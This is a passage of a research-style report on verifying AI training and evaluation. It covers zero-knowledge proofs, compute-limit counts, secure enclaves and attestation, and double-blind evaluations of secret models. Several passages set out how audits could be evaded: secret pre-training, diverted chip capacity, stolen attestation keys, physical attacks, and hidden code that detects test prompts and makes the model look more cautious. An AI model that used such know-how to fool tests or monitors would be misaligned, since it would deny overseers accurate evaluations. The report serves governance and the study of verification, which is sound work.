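*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reduces the verifier's work by combining the proofs of all the training steps into one certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes that takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. The training uses fixed-point numbers and approximates some functions to make the steps easier to prove. These changes raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2–3%.

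The certificate also covers the data's origin. Before training, the developer commits to a manifest that records the sources, licences and preprocessing of the data, and sets quotas for how much of each kind the run may use. The proof shows that the batches came from the committed data and counts them against the quotas, so a run that exceeds a quota cannot produce a valid certificate. The proof does not check that the manifest is accurate, so it will still be valid if the developer labels a pirated book as public domain.

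| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for commitments |
| Kaizen | Image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 s per step, plus 218 s for commitments |
| VeriLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | Language models, LoRA only | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s per step, plus 156–554 s for commitments |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | Language models, LoRA only | Not reported | 17–31 s per step |

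### Proving that a run protected privacy

A developer may want to show that its model doesn't give away the personal records it learned from. Differential privacy makes this precise: the probability of ending up with any particular model must be almost the same whether or not one person's record was in the data. To achieve this, the developer calculates the gradient gᵢ separately for each example and shortens it if it is longer than a limit C:

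clipped gradient = gᵢ × min(1, C/|gᵢ|)

Differentially private training clips each record's gradient to a maximum length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to 1, while one of length 0.5 stays as it is. The algorithm then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise. Clipping limits how far any single record can move the weights, and the noise helps hide whether the record had any effect.

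The proof has to show that the developer clipped every gradient and added the declared amount of noise. If the developer chose the noise freely, it could pick values close to zero and get a more accurate model with no privacy. The verifier can't supply the noise either, since anyone who knows it can subtract it. One solution is for the developer to commit to a secret random number, receive another from the verifier, and generate the noise from both.

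*PAC to the Future* (2026) explains that an early system, Confidential-DPproof, let a developer prove the privacy guarantee without revealing the data or the model. Liang and colleagues report that the proof process took about 100 hours for a model with 41,000 parameters and that the auditor had to stay online throughout. The process didn't produce a proof that could be passed on to anyone else.

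VeriDP, published in 2026, handles models with up to 11.2 million parameters. Xia and colleagues report that proving takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core, and that memory is the main limit. At those speeds, proving a training run of ten passes over 50,000 images would take between 2 and 49 days. That could suit a hospital with a small diagnostic model, but the largest language models have tens of thousands of times as many parameters.

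### Proving only the score

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving training steps by proving something about the finished model instead. Their protocol, zkLLMPoT, has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's average error in predicting the next token, and the range of scores it will accept.
2. The developer fixes the model's design and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
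4. The developer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights give the score it reports.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score falls in the range.

The developer commits to the model's weights before seeing the test texts, so it cannot train that version on them. The auditor therefore needs new texts for every new version of the model.

The proof covers only a forward pass, so the proving time doesn't depend on the number of training steps. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights takes a little over two minutes per billion parameters and is done once per model. They estimated the proving times by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on artificial data, and did not prove a complete pass of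 a real model. These estimates are plausible, since FlashProve and Sable prove inference for larger models in less time.

The auditor can choose other measures without changing the rest of the proof. To test for unfairness, it could compare the model's errors on texts about two groups of people. To test safety, it could score how strongly the model favours refusing a set of dangerous requests. A single text of 512 tokens gives a rough measurement, but proving the measurement on 100 such texts would take less than four hours for the 13-billion-parameter model.

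zkLLMPoT shows nothing about how a model was trained, although the "PoT" in its name stands for "proof of training". Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance. The method suits claims about what a model can do, but checking compliance with a rule about how much computation or which data a developer may use requires evidence from the training run.

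### A design for the largest training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to get that evidence in June 2026. Their system is for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and nobody has built it yet. It would work as follows:

1. Before the run, the developer commits to a specification of the training step, the dataset and the starting weights.
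2. During the run, the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step, including the layer's input and output. The developer publishes these hashes in a chain, so that it can't change an old one without changing all the later ones.
3. An independent device hashes the traffic between servers.
4. Once the chain is final, the auditor reveals a random selection of steps, layers and values to check.
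5. The developer reruns the selected parts and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the selected values match the hashes and follow from one another as the specification says.

The initial commitment is a single hash:

h = H( H(specification) ∥ R(data) ∥ R(W₀) )

H is a hash function, R is the root of a Merkle tree, W₀ is the starting weights, and ∥ means joining strings. The specification lists every operation in a step, along with the number formats, the order of additions, how chips communicate and the seeds that set the data order. The auditor sees only the specification's hash, so the model's design stays secret.

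The developer produces all the hashes except those from the device that independently records network traffic. Without that record, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. The values that one server sent to another must therefore match both the developer's hashes and the device's.

A random seed determines which training steps are checked. The auditor commits to the seed before training and reveals it only after signing the last link of the chain, so the developer can't plan its cheating around the checks and the auditor can't pick steps to suit an accusation. If the developer can't produce a value selected for checking, it fails the audit.

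The auditor also checks at the start that the specification describes what the machines actually do. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer runs and proves one complete training step on them.

### Proofs in the chips' own number format

Most proofs of inference prove an integer version of the model. Doing this for training would be a more serious problem, because rounding differences build up from step to step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want to prove the calculation that the chips actually performed.

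Sumcheck, at least in its usual form, can't verify this rounded arithmetic because it depends on exact arithmetic. The proof recalculates individual entries of each matrix product. A number in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, consists of a sign, an exponent and a short fraction. The proof treats these parts as whole numbers and uses about 90 equations, called constraints, to check one multiplication and addition, including the rounding. In Llama 3.1 405B, a typical entry is the sum of 16,384 products, so checking it takes about 1.5 million constraints.

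The auditor would check 4,605 random entries of most products. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. Sampling reduces the work for one full step of Llama 3.1 405B from 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints to 2.6 × 10¹³. Even so, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving the step would take 1,024 GPUs seven hours and cost about $14,000.

They therefore suggest a mixture of many narrow checks and a few broad ones for a run of 100,000 steps:

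| What the proof covers | Number of checks | Cost per check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
| A full step | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |

The total of $326,000 is about a third of a percent of a $100 million training budget.

### How far to trust the estimates

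Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. They contrast this overhead with the roughly 500,000 times that Baker and colleagues estimate for zero-knowledge proofs of training in a report from the research organisation RAND.

The new design avoids most of the cost of proving a whole training run by leaving nearly all of the run unproved. Even with sampling inside each step, proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget.

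The 2 to 10% overhead is also an estimate for a system that doesn't exist. Most of it comes from making training exactly repeatable, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured on a model with 7 billion parameters and assumed would be similar for one nearly 60 times as large. They expect the hashing to add 0.5 to 1.5%, but their test kernel added 1.6 to 3.3%. Xia and colleagues mention a related system for fine-tuning that commits to intermediate results and later reruns samples in trusted hardware, with a reported overhead of 11 to 36%. That system works differently, so its higher overhead doesn't refute the estimate, but it is a reason to wait for a full test.

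Sampling also limits what the audit can find. A developer that altered every operation in 1% of the steps would almost certainly fail at least one of the 10,000 narrow checks. If it altered only one operation in each of those steps, the ten full-step proofs would have only a 10% chance of including an affected step, and the narrow checks would seldom test the altered operation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that sampling 1,000 steps would lower the chance of missing such cheating to about 4 in 100,000. At $14,000 each, those proofs would cost $14 million.

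The network device monitors traffic between servers but not between the chips inside a server, where much of the communication takes place when developers split layers across chips. The design also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres. These are serious omissions because the strongest models depend heavily on experts and reinforcement learning. To extend the design to mixture-of-experts models, the developer would have to commit to the route each token takes through the experts. For reinforcement learning, the developer would have to commit to the seeds used to generate the model's attempts and to the program or model that scores them.

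Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems: three about the proofs, two about repeatable computation, four about hardware and its faults, three about the kinds of training just mentioned, and one about converting ordinary training code into a specification. They consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass in the chips' own number format, which nobody has done even for a language model with a million parameters. If that is infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

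Hardware faults are a problem here, as they are for exact replay. The designers expect a run of this size to have between 100 and 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error.

### A running count of operations

The design looks most promising for a limit on computation, because a developer can't exceed such a limit by much without changing a large part of the run. Before training, the developer adds the limit to its initial commitment. Each proof of a step then includes a running total, which the proof updates and compares with the limit:

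F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step  and  F(t) ≤ F_max

F(t) is the number of operations up to step t. F_step is the number of operations in one step, which the proof calculates from the secret specification. The auditor sees the total but not the specification.

For example, take a dense model with 405 billion parameters that reads 16 million tokens per step. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass, so

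F_step ≈ 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 16 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁹

If the limit is 10²⁵ operations, the total stays within it for about 257,000 steps. After that the comparison fails, and the developer can't produce a valid proof of another step. The addition and comparison take almost no computation.

The difficulty is making sure that the developer really ran what it specified, because a false specification would give a false total. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider four ways to cheat:

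- If the model has wider layers than declared, the Merkle tree of its starting weights has the wrong shape. Opening one weight at the start reveals this.
- If it has more layers than declared, the gradient at the last declared layer doesn't match the specification, and the servers exchange too much data. One well-chosen check is enough.
- If the developer trains on α times as much data as it committed to, only a fraction 1/α of the steps use committed data. The chance that Q random checks reveal this is 1 − α^(−Q). Two checks give 99% for ten times the data, seven give 99% for twice the data, and 49 are needed for an extra 10%.
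- If the developer runs more steps than declared, the network device counts more exchanges between servers than there are links in the chain.

They estimate that checking all four would cost only $15,000 to $25,000. That low cost makes checking a limit on computation a much better first use than guaranteeing that every detail of the run was as claimed.

A developer could still get around the count by doing most of the training in secret before the official run and committing to the result as its starting weights. The initial commitment fixes those weights but doesn't show that they are random. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list proof of the starting weights' origin as a future upgrade. A simple remedy would be to generate the weights from a public random seed, so that the first proof could check them. This wouldn't help with a model that legitimately builds on an earlier one, which would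 need a count for its predecessor too.

The count also leaves out undeclared runs on other machines and work that stays inside a single server.

### Why it is harder to prove that data was left out

To prove that it trained on a document, a developer only needs to show one training step that used the document. The developer opens the Merkle path to the document, then proves that the step included it. A developer could use this method to show that it trained on a required set of safety examples.

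To prove that it did not train on a document, the developer must show that the document is absent from the committed dataset and that no training step used anything outside that dataset. The proof has to cover the whole run, because using the document in even one step would make the claim false.

A sorted Merkle tree can show that the training data contains no exact copy of a work, but most copyright holders and regulators would also want to rule out slightly altered copies, excerpts, paraphrases and translations. That requires a program that recognises forbidden content.

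Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier inside the proof on a random sample of the data. This supports a claim that the forbidden share is small, but not that it is zero. If the classifier flags nothing in 459 random documents, the auditor can be 99% confident that it would flag less than 1% of the dataset. In a dataset of a billion documents, up to ten million could still be forbidden. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor would have to sample about 4.6 million documents. Showing that the dataset contains no forbidden documents would require checking every document with a classifier that never misses one.

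Proving that a dataset is clean doesn't prove that the training run used nothing else. A developer could add forbidden text in a few training steps, which random checks would probably miss. For a small model, a proof of every step would prevent this. Melissaris and colleagues suggest combining proofs of training with proofs about the dataset to show that a developer excluded copyrighted material. The guarantee is much weaker for the largest models, where an auditor can feasibly check only a sample of the steps.

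Forbidden material can also influence a model indirectly. The developer might train on summaries of it, train on text generated by another model that learned from it, or start from the weights of such a model. A proof that the original material was absent from the training run could still be valid in each case.

Measuring a finished model's error on a passage can't reliably confirm or refute that the passage was used in training, according to research cited by Akgül and colleagues. A low error suggests that the model has memorised the passage, and zkLLMPoT can prove such a score. But the model may have learned a famous passage from quotations elsewhere, and a high error may mean only that the passage appeared once in training and the model didn't retain it. Akgül and colleagues conclude that a developer has to commit to its data in advance.

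A regulator may have more success asking a developer to prove that all its training data came from an approved list of collections than asking it to prove that the data contained nothing forbidden. If the collections are public, anyone can search them for forbidden material, and the developer needs only a Merkle path to show that a sampled record belongs to one of them. This would work well for a medical model trained on a few official datasets. Developers of the largest models keep much of their data secret, so someone they trust would first have to inspect it.

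## Secure enclaves: hardware that vouches for what it ran

The trusted inspector could be a program. A developer might let it read secret training data, and a regulator might accept its result, if both knew exactly which program was running and that nobody could interfere with it. A secure enclave can provide this assurance. It is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter through software, and the processor can sign an attestation of what it loaded there.

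Enclaves replace most of the mathematics of zero-knowledge proofs with trust in a chip, but they are much faster. On recent hardware, an enclave can slow a model down by a few percent, while generating a zero-knowledge proof of an answer takes at least 40 times as long as computing the answer.

### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to run a secret model in someone else's data centre, and to unlock the weights only on a machine that runs approved software. The process starts in the factory, where the manufacturer fuses a secret key into the processor. This key certifies a second key that signs attestations, and a chain of certificates links both to the manufacturer, as Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.)

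When the server starts, it loads its software in layers: the firmware, the operating system and finally the program that runs the model. Before a new layer runs, the machine hashes it and updates a register in the hardware:

new value = H(old value ∥ H(next layer))

As before, ∥ means joining strings. Software can update the register in this way but can't set it to a value of its choice. Changing one line of any layer, or loading the layers in a different order, gives a different final value.

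Next, the developer's key server, which holds the decryption key for the weights, sends the machine a fresh random number. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. The processor signs a report containing the random number, the register's value, the firmware version and the temporary public key. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report. Including the public key prevents the operator from presenting a genuine report from one machine and collecting the secrets on another.

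The key server checks the signature and the certificates, and compares the register with the expected value. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, so that only the enclave can open it. If anything differs, it sends nothing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes this kind of exchange for protecting both a model and its users' data. (Pattern Labs, a security company, now calls itself Irregular.)

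A user can do the same check before sending a prompt, and a regulator can do it to find out what a machine is running. The register identifies the program that loads the model but not necessarily the model itself. To show that the weights are the ones evaluators tested, the approved program also has to hash the weights and add the result to the report.

### What a matching value leaves open

The verifier still has to know what the approved software does. It can read the source code, but it must also confirm that this code produced the program with the expected hash. If the developer compiled the program alone, it could have added something that isn't in the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that each party compile the code separately and check that the results are identical. This is often difficult because small differences between computers can change the compiled program.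 Developers may also regard the code that serves their models as a trade secret.

Settings are another weak point. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design for private AI and stressed the danger of measuring too little. If the register doesn't cover a setting that affects how the program behaves, an operator can change that setting and still produce a valid attestation. Someone could also use a flaw in the operating system to alter the software after start-up. If the verifier still accepts an old version with a known security hole, an attacker can load that version.

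Even a complete measurement covers only one virtual machine, and a server can run several that are isolated from each other. Every attestation a verifier receives could therefore be valid while the operator secretly uses some of the server's capacity for other work. If an operator with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, diverted 1% of their capacity this way, it could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than four months. That is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

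### Where trust takes over from mathematics

This scheme's signatures and memory encryption both rest on computational hardness. Nobody can feasibly forge the processor's signature without its key. The processor also encrypts what it writes to separate memory chips, so an operator who copies that memory can't feasibly read it without another key held inside the processor.

Attestation also depends on trust, above all in the manufacturer. Anyone who has a chip's secret key, or can certify a new one, can sign a report for any software without running it. The manufacturer must therefore have created the keys honestly, kept no copies, and guarded the key that certifies all the others. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, which makes it infeasible to fake the computation, an attestation only makes it infeasible to fake a signature without the key, so if a key leaks, a verifier can't distinguish a false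 report signed with it from a true one.

Some services require customers to trust the chip's manufacturer to check the attestation as well as to make the chip. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product in which a separate service, Intel Trust Authority, checks the attestation before the customer sends any data. The customer doesn't have to do the check itself or take Cohere's word, but when the processor comes from Intel, it relies on Intel for both the chip and the check.

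The manufacturer must also have designed the isolation correctly. Researchers have repeatedly found ways for other software on the same machine to learn an enclave's secrets, often by exploiting features that make processors fast. Manufacturers can patch many of these flaws. A verifier can tell from the firmware version in the report whether the operator has installed the patches, but not whether the enclave has flaws that nobody has disclosed.

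### Extending the enclave to AI chips

The first enclaves protected only the CPU, but large models run on GPUs. Nvidia's H100 GPU has its own fused key and signs its own report. The CPU's enclave and the GPU agree on a shared key and encrypt everything that passes between them, and the verifier checks the reports from both chips. An operator can also attach an accelerator without these features to a CPU enclave, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, partly because the data travels between the chips unencrypted.

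Large models also need many GPUs that constantly exchange data. In April 2026 Ansari still described GPU enclaves as limited to a single chip. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation encrypts the links between the GPUs in a server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of an enclave that spans eight of these GPUs.

Links between servers are still a problem. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly through their network cards, but Nvidia blocks this when the protection is on, so the data has to go through both CPUs over a slow encrypted path. A new standard would allow the network card to join the enclave, but the system that Asad and Grunseid tested doesn't support it yet.

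### What the protection costs

In an early test, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the language model GPT-2-XL took three times as long to train on four GPUs with protection as without it, even after they had grouped small messages into larger ones (*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*). For inference on the H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that identified transfers between CPU and GPU as an important source of overhead.

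Asad and Grunseid's results on Blackwell are much better. They ran each workload on the same server with the protection on and off:

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% less output |
| Inference on one GPU, adapted software | Typically about 1% less output, 6.5% at worst |
| Inference on four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% less output |
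| Inference on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% less output |
| Inference on eight GPUs, short answers | 14% less output |
| Training on eight GPUs | 11–13% more time |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time |

The rows cover different models, so only the comparison within each row is exact. The pattern arises because the GPUs calculate as fast as before and nearly all the extra time goes into communication.

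With protection, each command from the CPU to a GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer, which adds up when a program sends many small ones. In one test, a step with 181 separate commands took 2.4 times as long with protection as without. When the program bundled the commands into one, the protected step took only 4% longer. Standard software also makes the GPU wait while it copies each new token back to the CPU, which explains most of the loss in the first row. Moving that copy to a separate thread removes the wait.

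Encrypting traffic between GPUs reduces the bandwidth of those links by 10–18%, and software can't remove this loss. It matters most in training and prompt processing, when the GPUs exchange the most data.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but their figures are credible because they varied only the protection. They didn't test whether the protection resists attack. Their figures also cover only one server, so we can infer little from them about training the largest models. The 16,384 GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 405B would fill 2,048 such servers.

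*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report by the workshop's organisers, concludes that current enclaves are typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The Blackwell results are consistent with this. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, so a larger model has to be split across servers, and the fast connection isn't available between them.

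For smaller training jobs, an attestation could replace the replays and proofs described in earlier sections. The hardware would sign a statement giving the hashes of the program, the data it ran on, and the weights it produced. Aguirre and Millet (2024) demonstrated this for fine-tuning in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, using a security chip found in most servers. Their prototype didn't cover training from scratch, and no third party had audited it.

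### Systems in use

Technology companies already run enclaves for AI on a large scale, mainly to assure users that the companies themselves can't read their data. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system for its Gemini models. A user's device connects to an enclave on an AMD processor, which passes the request to Google's own AI chips. Google has hardened these chips, removed administrators' access and tied them to its Titan security chip, though they aren't enclaves in the usual sense. The machines check each other's attestations before exchanging data over an encrypted connection. Google can therefore run one service across many servers, which suggests that the limits of Nvidia's current system aren't fundamental.

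Google's design leaves most of the checking to Google. The company checks each machine's attestation against its own reference values before issuing the machine a secret key. Users' devices accept any server that holds such a key. An outside auditor reviewed the design, and Google publishes hashes of the server programs. But at launch, outside experts couldn't inspect the attestations to confirm that the servers ran those programs, though Google listed this as a future step.

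Apple's Private Cloud Compute began in 2024 on Apple's own chips. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish every program for inspection and says that users' devices will trust only software it has approved. Google's engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the software underneath the enclaves is open source.

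Apple supplements enclaves with a public-style ledger of its hardware. It can add entries but not remove them, which makes it harder to slip in a compromised machine. For components that could leak users' data, chips from at least two independent manufacturers must attest to the software, so stealing one manufacturer's key would not be enough to fake an attestation. A regulator could ask for the same arrangement.

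Gloria Z argues that AI oversight could build on such products. If a company already proves to its users that it runs a particular program, that program could also pass every request through safety filters and record the computing used. An auditor could then check the attestation as a user does, without seeing anyone's conversations. Companies would have commercial reasons to pay for most of the work. An enclave could also run an evaluator's secret tests on a developer's secret model.

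### Who controls the building

Researchers with physical access have extracted secrets from current enclaves. Manufacturers generally place such attacks out of scope, because they designed enclaves mainly to stop hostile software and administrators working remotely. That exclusion is reasonable for a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company. The company has little to gain from attacking its own hardware, and it can use guards, locked cages and cameras to stop a rogue employee. Google lists the physical security of its data centres among the protections of Private AI Compute.

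AI oversight reverses the situation. When a developer or a state has to prove something about its own data centre, the party with a motive to cheat also employs the guards there. It can practise on identical chips elsewhere, take as long as it likes and try again after each failure. If an attack succeeds, it can sign false reports that a chip ran approved software.

A register of all the chips and their keys would let the verifier limit the damage from one stolen key. The prover can't plausibly attribute the work of a thousand chips to one, so it would need keys from many chips to hide a large training run. But a prover that can extract one key can probably extract more.

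A verifier that doesn't control the building therefore needs some protection around the chips. Participants at the AViD workshop discussed enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it, and Ansari argues that reliable evidence of tampering is a more realistic goal than a chip nobody can break into. Such evidence would deter a prover who fears exposure. But someone has to inspect the enclosures, so enclaves reduce the need for inspectors but don't eliminate it. Ansari judges that enclaves on AI chips still need research before they are fit for governance. The workshop report likewise concludes that attestations from inside a hostile state's data centre are probably insufficient on their own.

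### Whether rival states could share a chip

A national regulator is fairly well placed to use enclaves because it can question the manufacturer, send inspectors and fine a developer that cheats. It may also care more about careless or cost-cutting companies than about ones willing to attack their own chips. Enclaves are already available for this purpose and cheap enough for regular use.

An agreement between the United States and China would be much harder to verify this way. American companies design the leading processors that have enclaves. If the United States used them to prove what its data centres did, China would have to trust that no American agency had obtained the manufacturers' keys or a backdoor into the chips. If China used the same chips, the United States might trust the manufacturer, but China would have physical control of the chips.

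The two states could try to develop a chip that both trust. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of inspecting hardware the biggest obstacle to using enclaves for treaties, but expects it to shrink. Engineers have published open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, and some are already in commercial products. Components that distrustful parties share often become public, as happened with encryption algorithms.

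Sceptics reply that rival states shouldn't rely on any shared chip, however open its design. Each state would need to know that the finished chip matches the design, but a factory can make malicious changes without altering the visible layout. No accepted method can prove that a complex chip contains no hidden weakness. Arms-control researchers spent decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for inspecting nuclear warheads, and succeeded only with very simple devices. States would be safer if each checked the evidence with its own processors and they compared the results.

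The sceptics have the stronger case for any treaty in the next few years. Open designs exist for small security chips, but an enclave for AI also depends on a GPU with tens of billions of transistors. Factories also remain almost impossible for outsiders to inspect. A treaty does not have to wait for a shared chip, because some proposed systems do not need one.

### Combining enclaves with spot checks

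Enclaves can be combined with zero-knowledge proofs so that the verifier doesn't rely on the hardware alone. A provider could run its model in an enclave, commit to every attested answer, and then prove a random sample that the verifier picks. The enclave would add a few percent to the computing bill. Proving one answer in 100,000, at 90 times the computation needed to generate it, would add less than 0.1%.

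Random proof checks and enclaves fail in different circumstances. Random checks seldom catch a provider that cheats on one answer in a million, but a provider using an enclave would have to break the hardware to cheat even once. If it did break the hardware and then falsified 1% of its answers, proofs for a few hundred randomly chosen answers would probably expose it, because their soundness doesn't depend on the chip. A failed proof would also give the verifier a reason to stop trusting that chip's attestations.

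The proofs would match only if the provider served the integer version of its model. Rerunning the sampled answers avoids this restriction, but the machine that reruns them needs the weights. Gloria Z suggests rerunning them in a second enclave, which keeps both the model and the users' data private. It should use another manufacturer's chip and be in a building the provider doesn't control, because otherwise the same attack could defeat both enclaves.

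## Testing a secret model with secret tests inside an enclave

An evaluator testing a closed model usually sends questions through the developer's interface, where the developer can read them. To keep the questions secret, the evaluator would need the model's weights so it could run the model on its own machines. Developers refuse to hand over the weights because they are extremely expensive to produce and a thief could use them without any safeguards. Evaluators want secrecy because a test loses its value once its questions enter a model's training data, and because some questions, such as those about biological weapons, may be dangerous or classified.

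Leaks of this kind are common. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. A developer can promise not to log an evaluator's prompts, but the evaluator can't check whether the developer keeps that promise. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights so that it could keep its test secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements neglect evaluators' privacy in particular.

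### A protocol that protects both sides

An enclave can resolve this standoff by acting as neutral ground that neither side can look into:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that the enclave will run. Each inspects the source code and works out the hash it should produce.
2. One of them starts the enclave, and each checks its attestation.
3. The developer encrypts the weights, and the evaluator encrypts the questions, so that only the enclave can read them.
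4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as a single score.
5. The processor signs a statement that ties the result to the hash of the model and the hash of the test. The enclave then shuts down and its memory is lost.

Inspecting the code is difficult because it may also be secret. The developer's program reveals the model's design, and the evaluator's program may reveal what the test is meant to detect. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on even secret programs being made of simple public operations, such as adding two matrices. Each side may black out parts of its code if a tool confirms that those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

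This protects the questions, but the results could still be misleading, because blacked-out code could detect that a prompt looks like a test and make the model's answer more cautious.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which the evaluator shows its test to a regulator but not to the developer. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so the test code can't interfere with anything else, and publishes the signed score in a public log.

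The prototype used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for knowledge, XSum for summarising news articles, and ToxicChat for toxic replies. They compared it with the same model on unprotected CPUs and a 16-bit version on an unprotected GPU:

| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No protection, 4 CPU cores | No protection, GPU |
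|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave made the model only 10% slower, but it more than doubled the cost because it required a larger server. Running without a GPU raised the cost far more. Each token cost about 48 times as much in the enclave as on the GPU, according to the figures in the table. Schnabl and colleagues say 21.7 times, which matches their CPU run outside the enclave. At these speeds, writing 500 summaries of 38 tokens each takes almost three hours in the enclave and a minute and a half on the GPU. Enclaves that include GPUs have since removed most of this extra cost.

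The difference in MMLU accuracy between the two CPU runs is small enough to be due to chance. The GPU version scored 7.5 percentage points higher than the enclave version, mainly because it used more precise weights and accepted longer prompts.

The design lets a developer test a compressed copy of a model and deploy the full version. The enclave makes the copy and signs a statement that the copy came from the full model. The statement would be true, but the copy's score could understate what the deployed model can do, which is a dangerous error in a test for hazardous abilities.

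Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit in enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which one to trust. This makes the score harder to fake, but it also makes the weights and the questions easier to steal, since an attacker would need to break only one of the enclaves.

### From a rehearsal to real secrets

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has run the best-documented trials with AI developers. Its program PySyft lets two organisations submit code and data, approve each other's code and run it in an enclave. In 2024 OpenMined tested this process with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret tests. The evaluator could also see the model's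 full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Transferring the data, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing and approving the computation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) cites this trial as a sign that routine outside audits are achievable. OpenMined's later account, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, acknowledges that the trial did not achieve the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

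Google DeepMind announced that step in August 2026. In two trials, outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller closed models, in an enclave with a single H100 GPU. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

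*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. Keeping the prompts secret depends on trusting Google more than "double-blind" suggests, because an enclave's guarantees assume that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't collude, and Google was the cloud company.

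Trask and colleagues disclose further gaps in their report on the trials. Some of Google's code used proprietary operations that the evaluators could not inspect or put on an approved list, and AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash, because the build requires Google's private signing keys.

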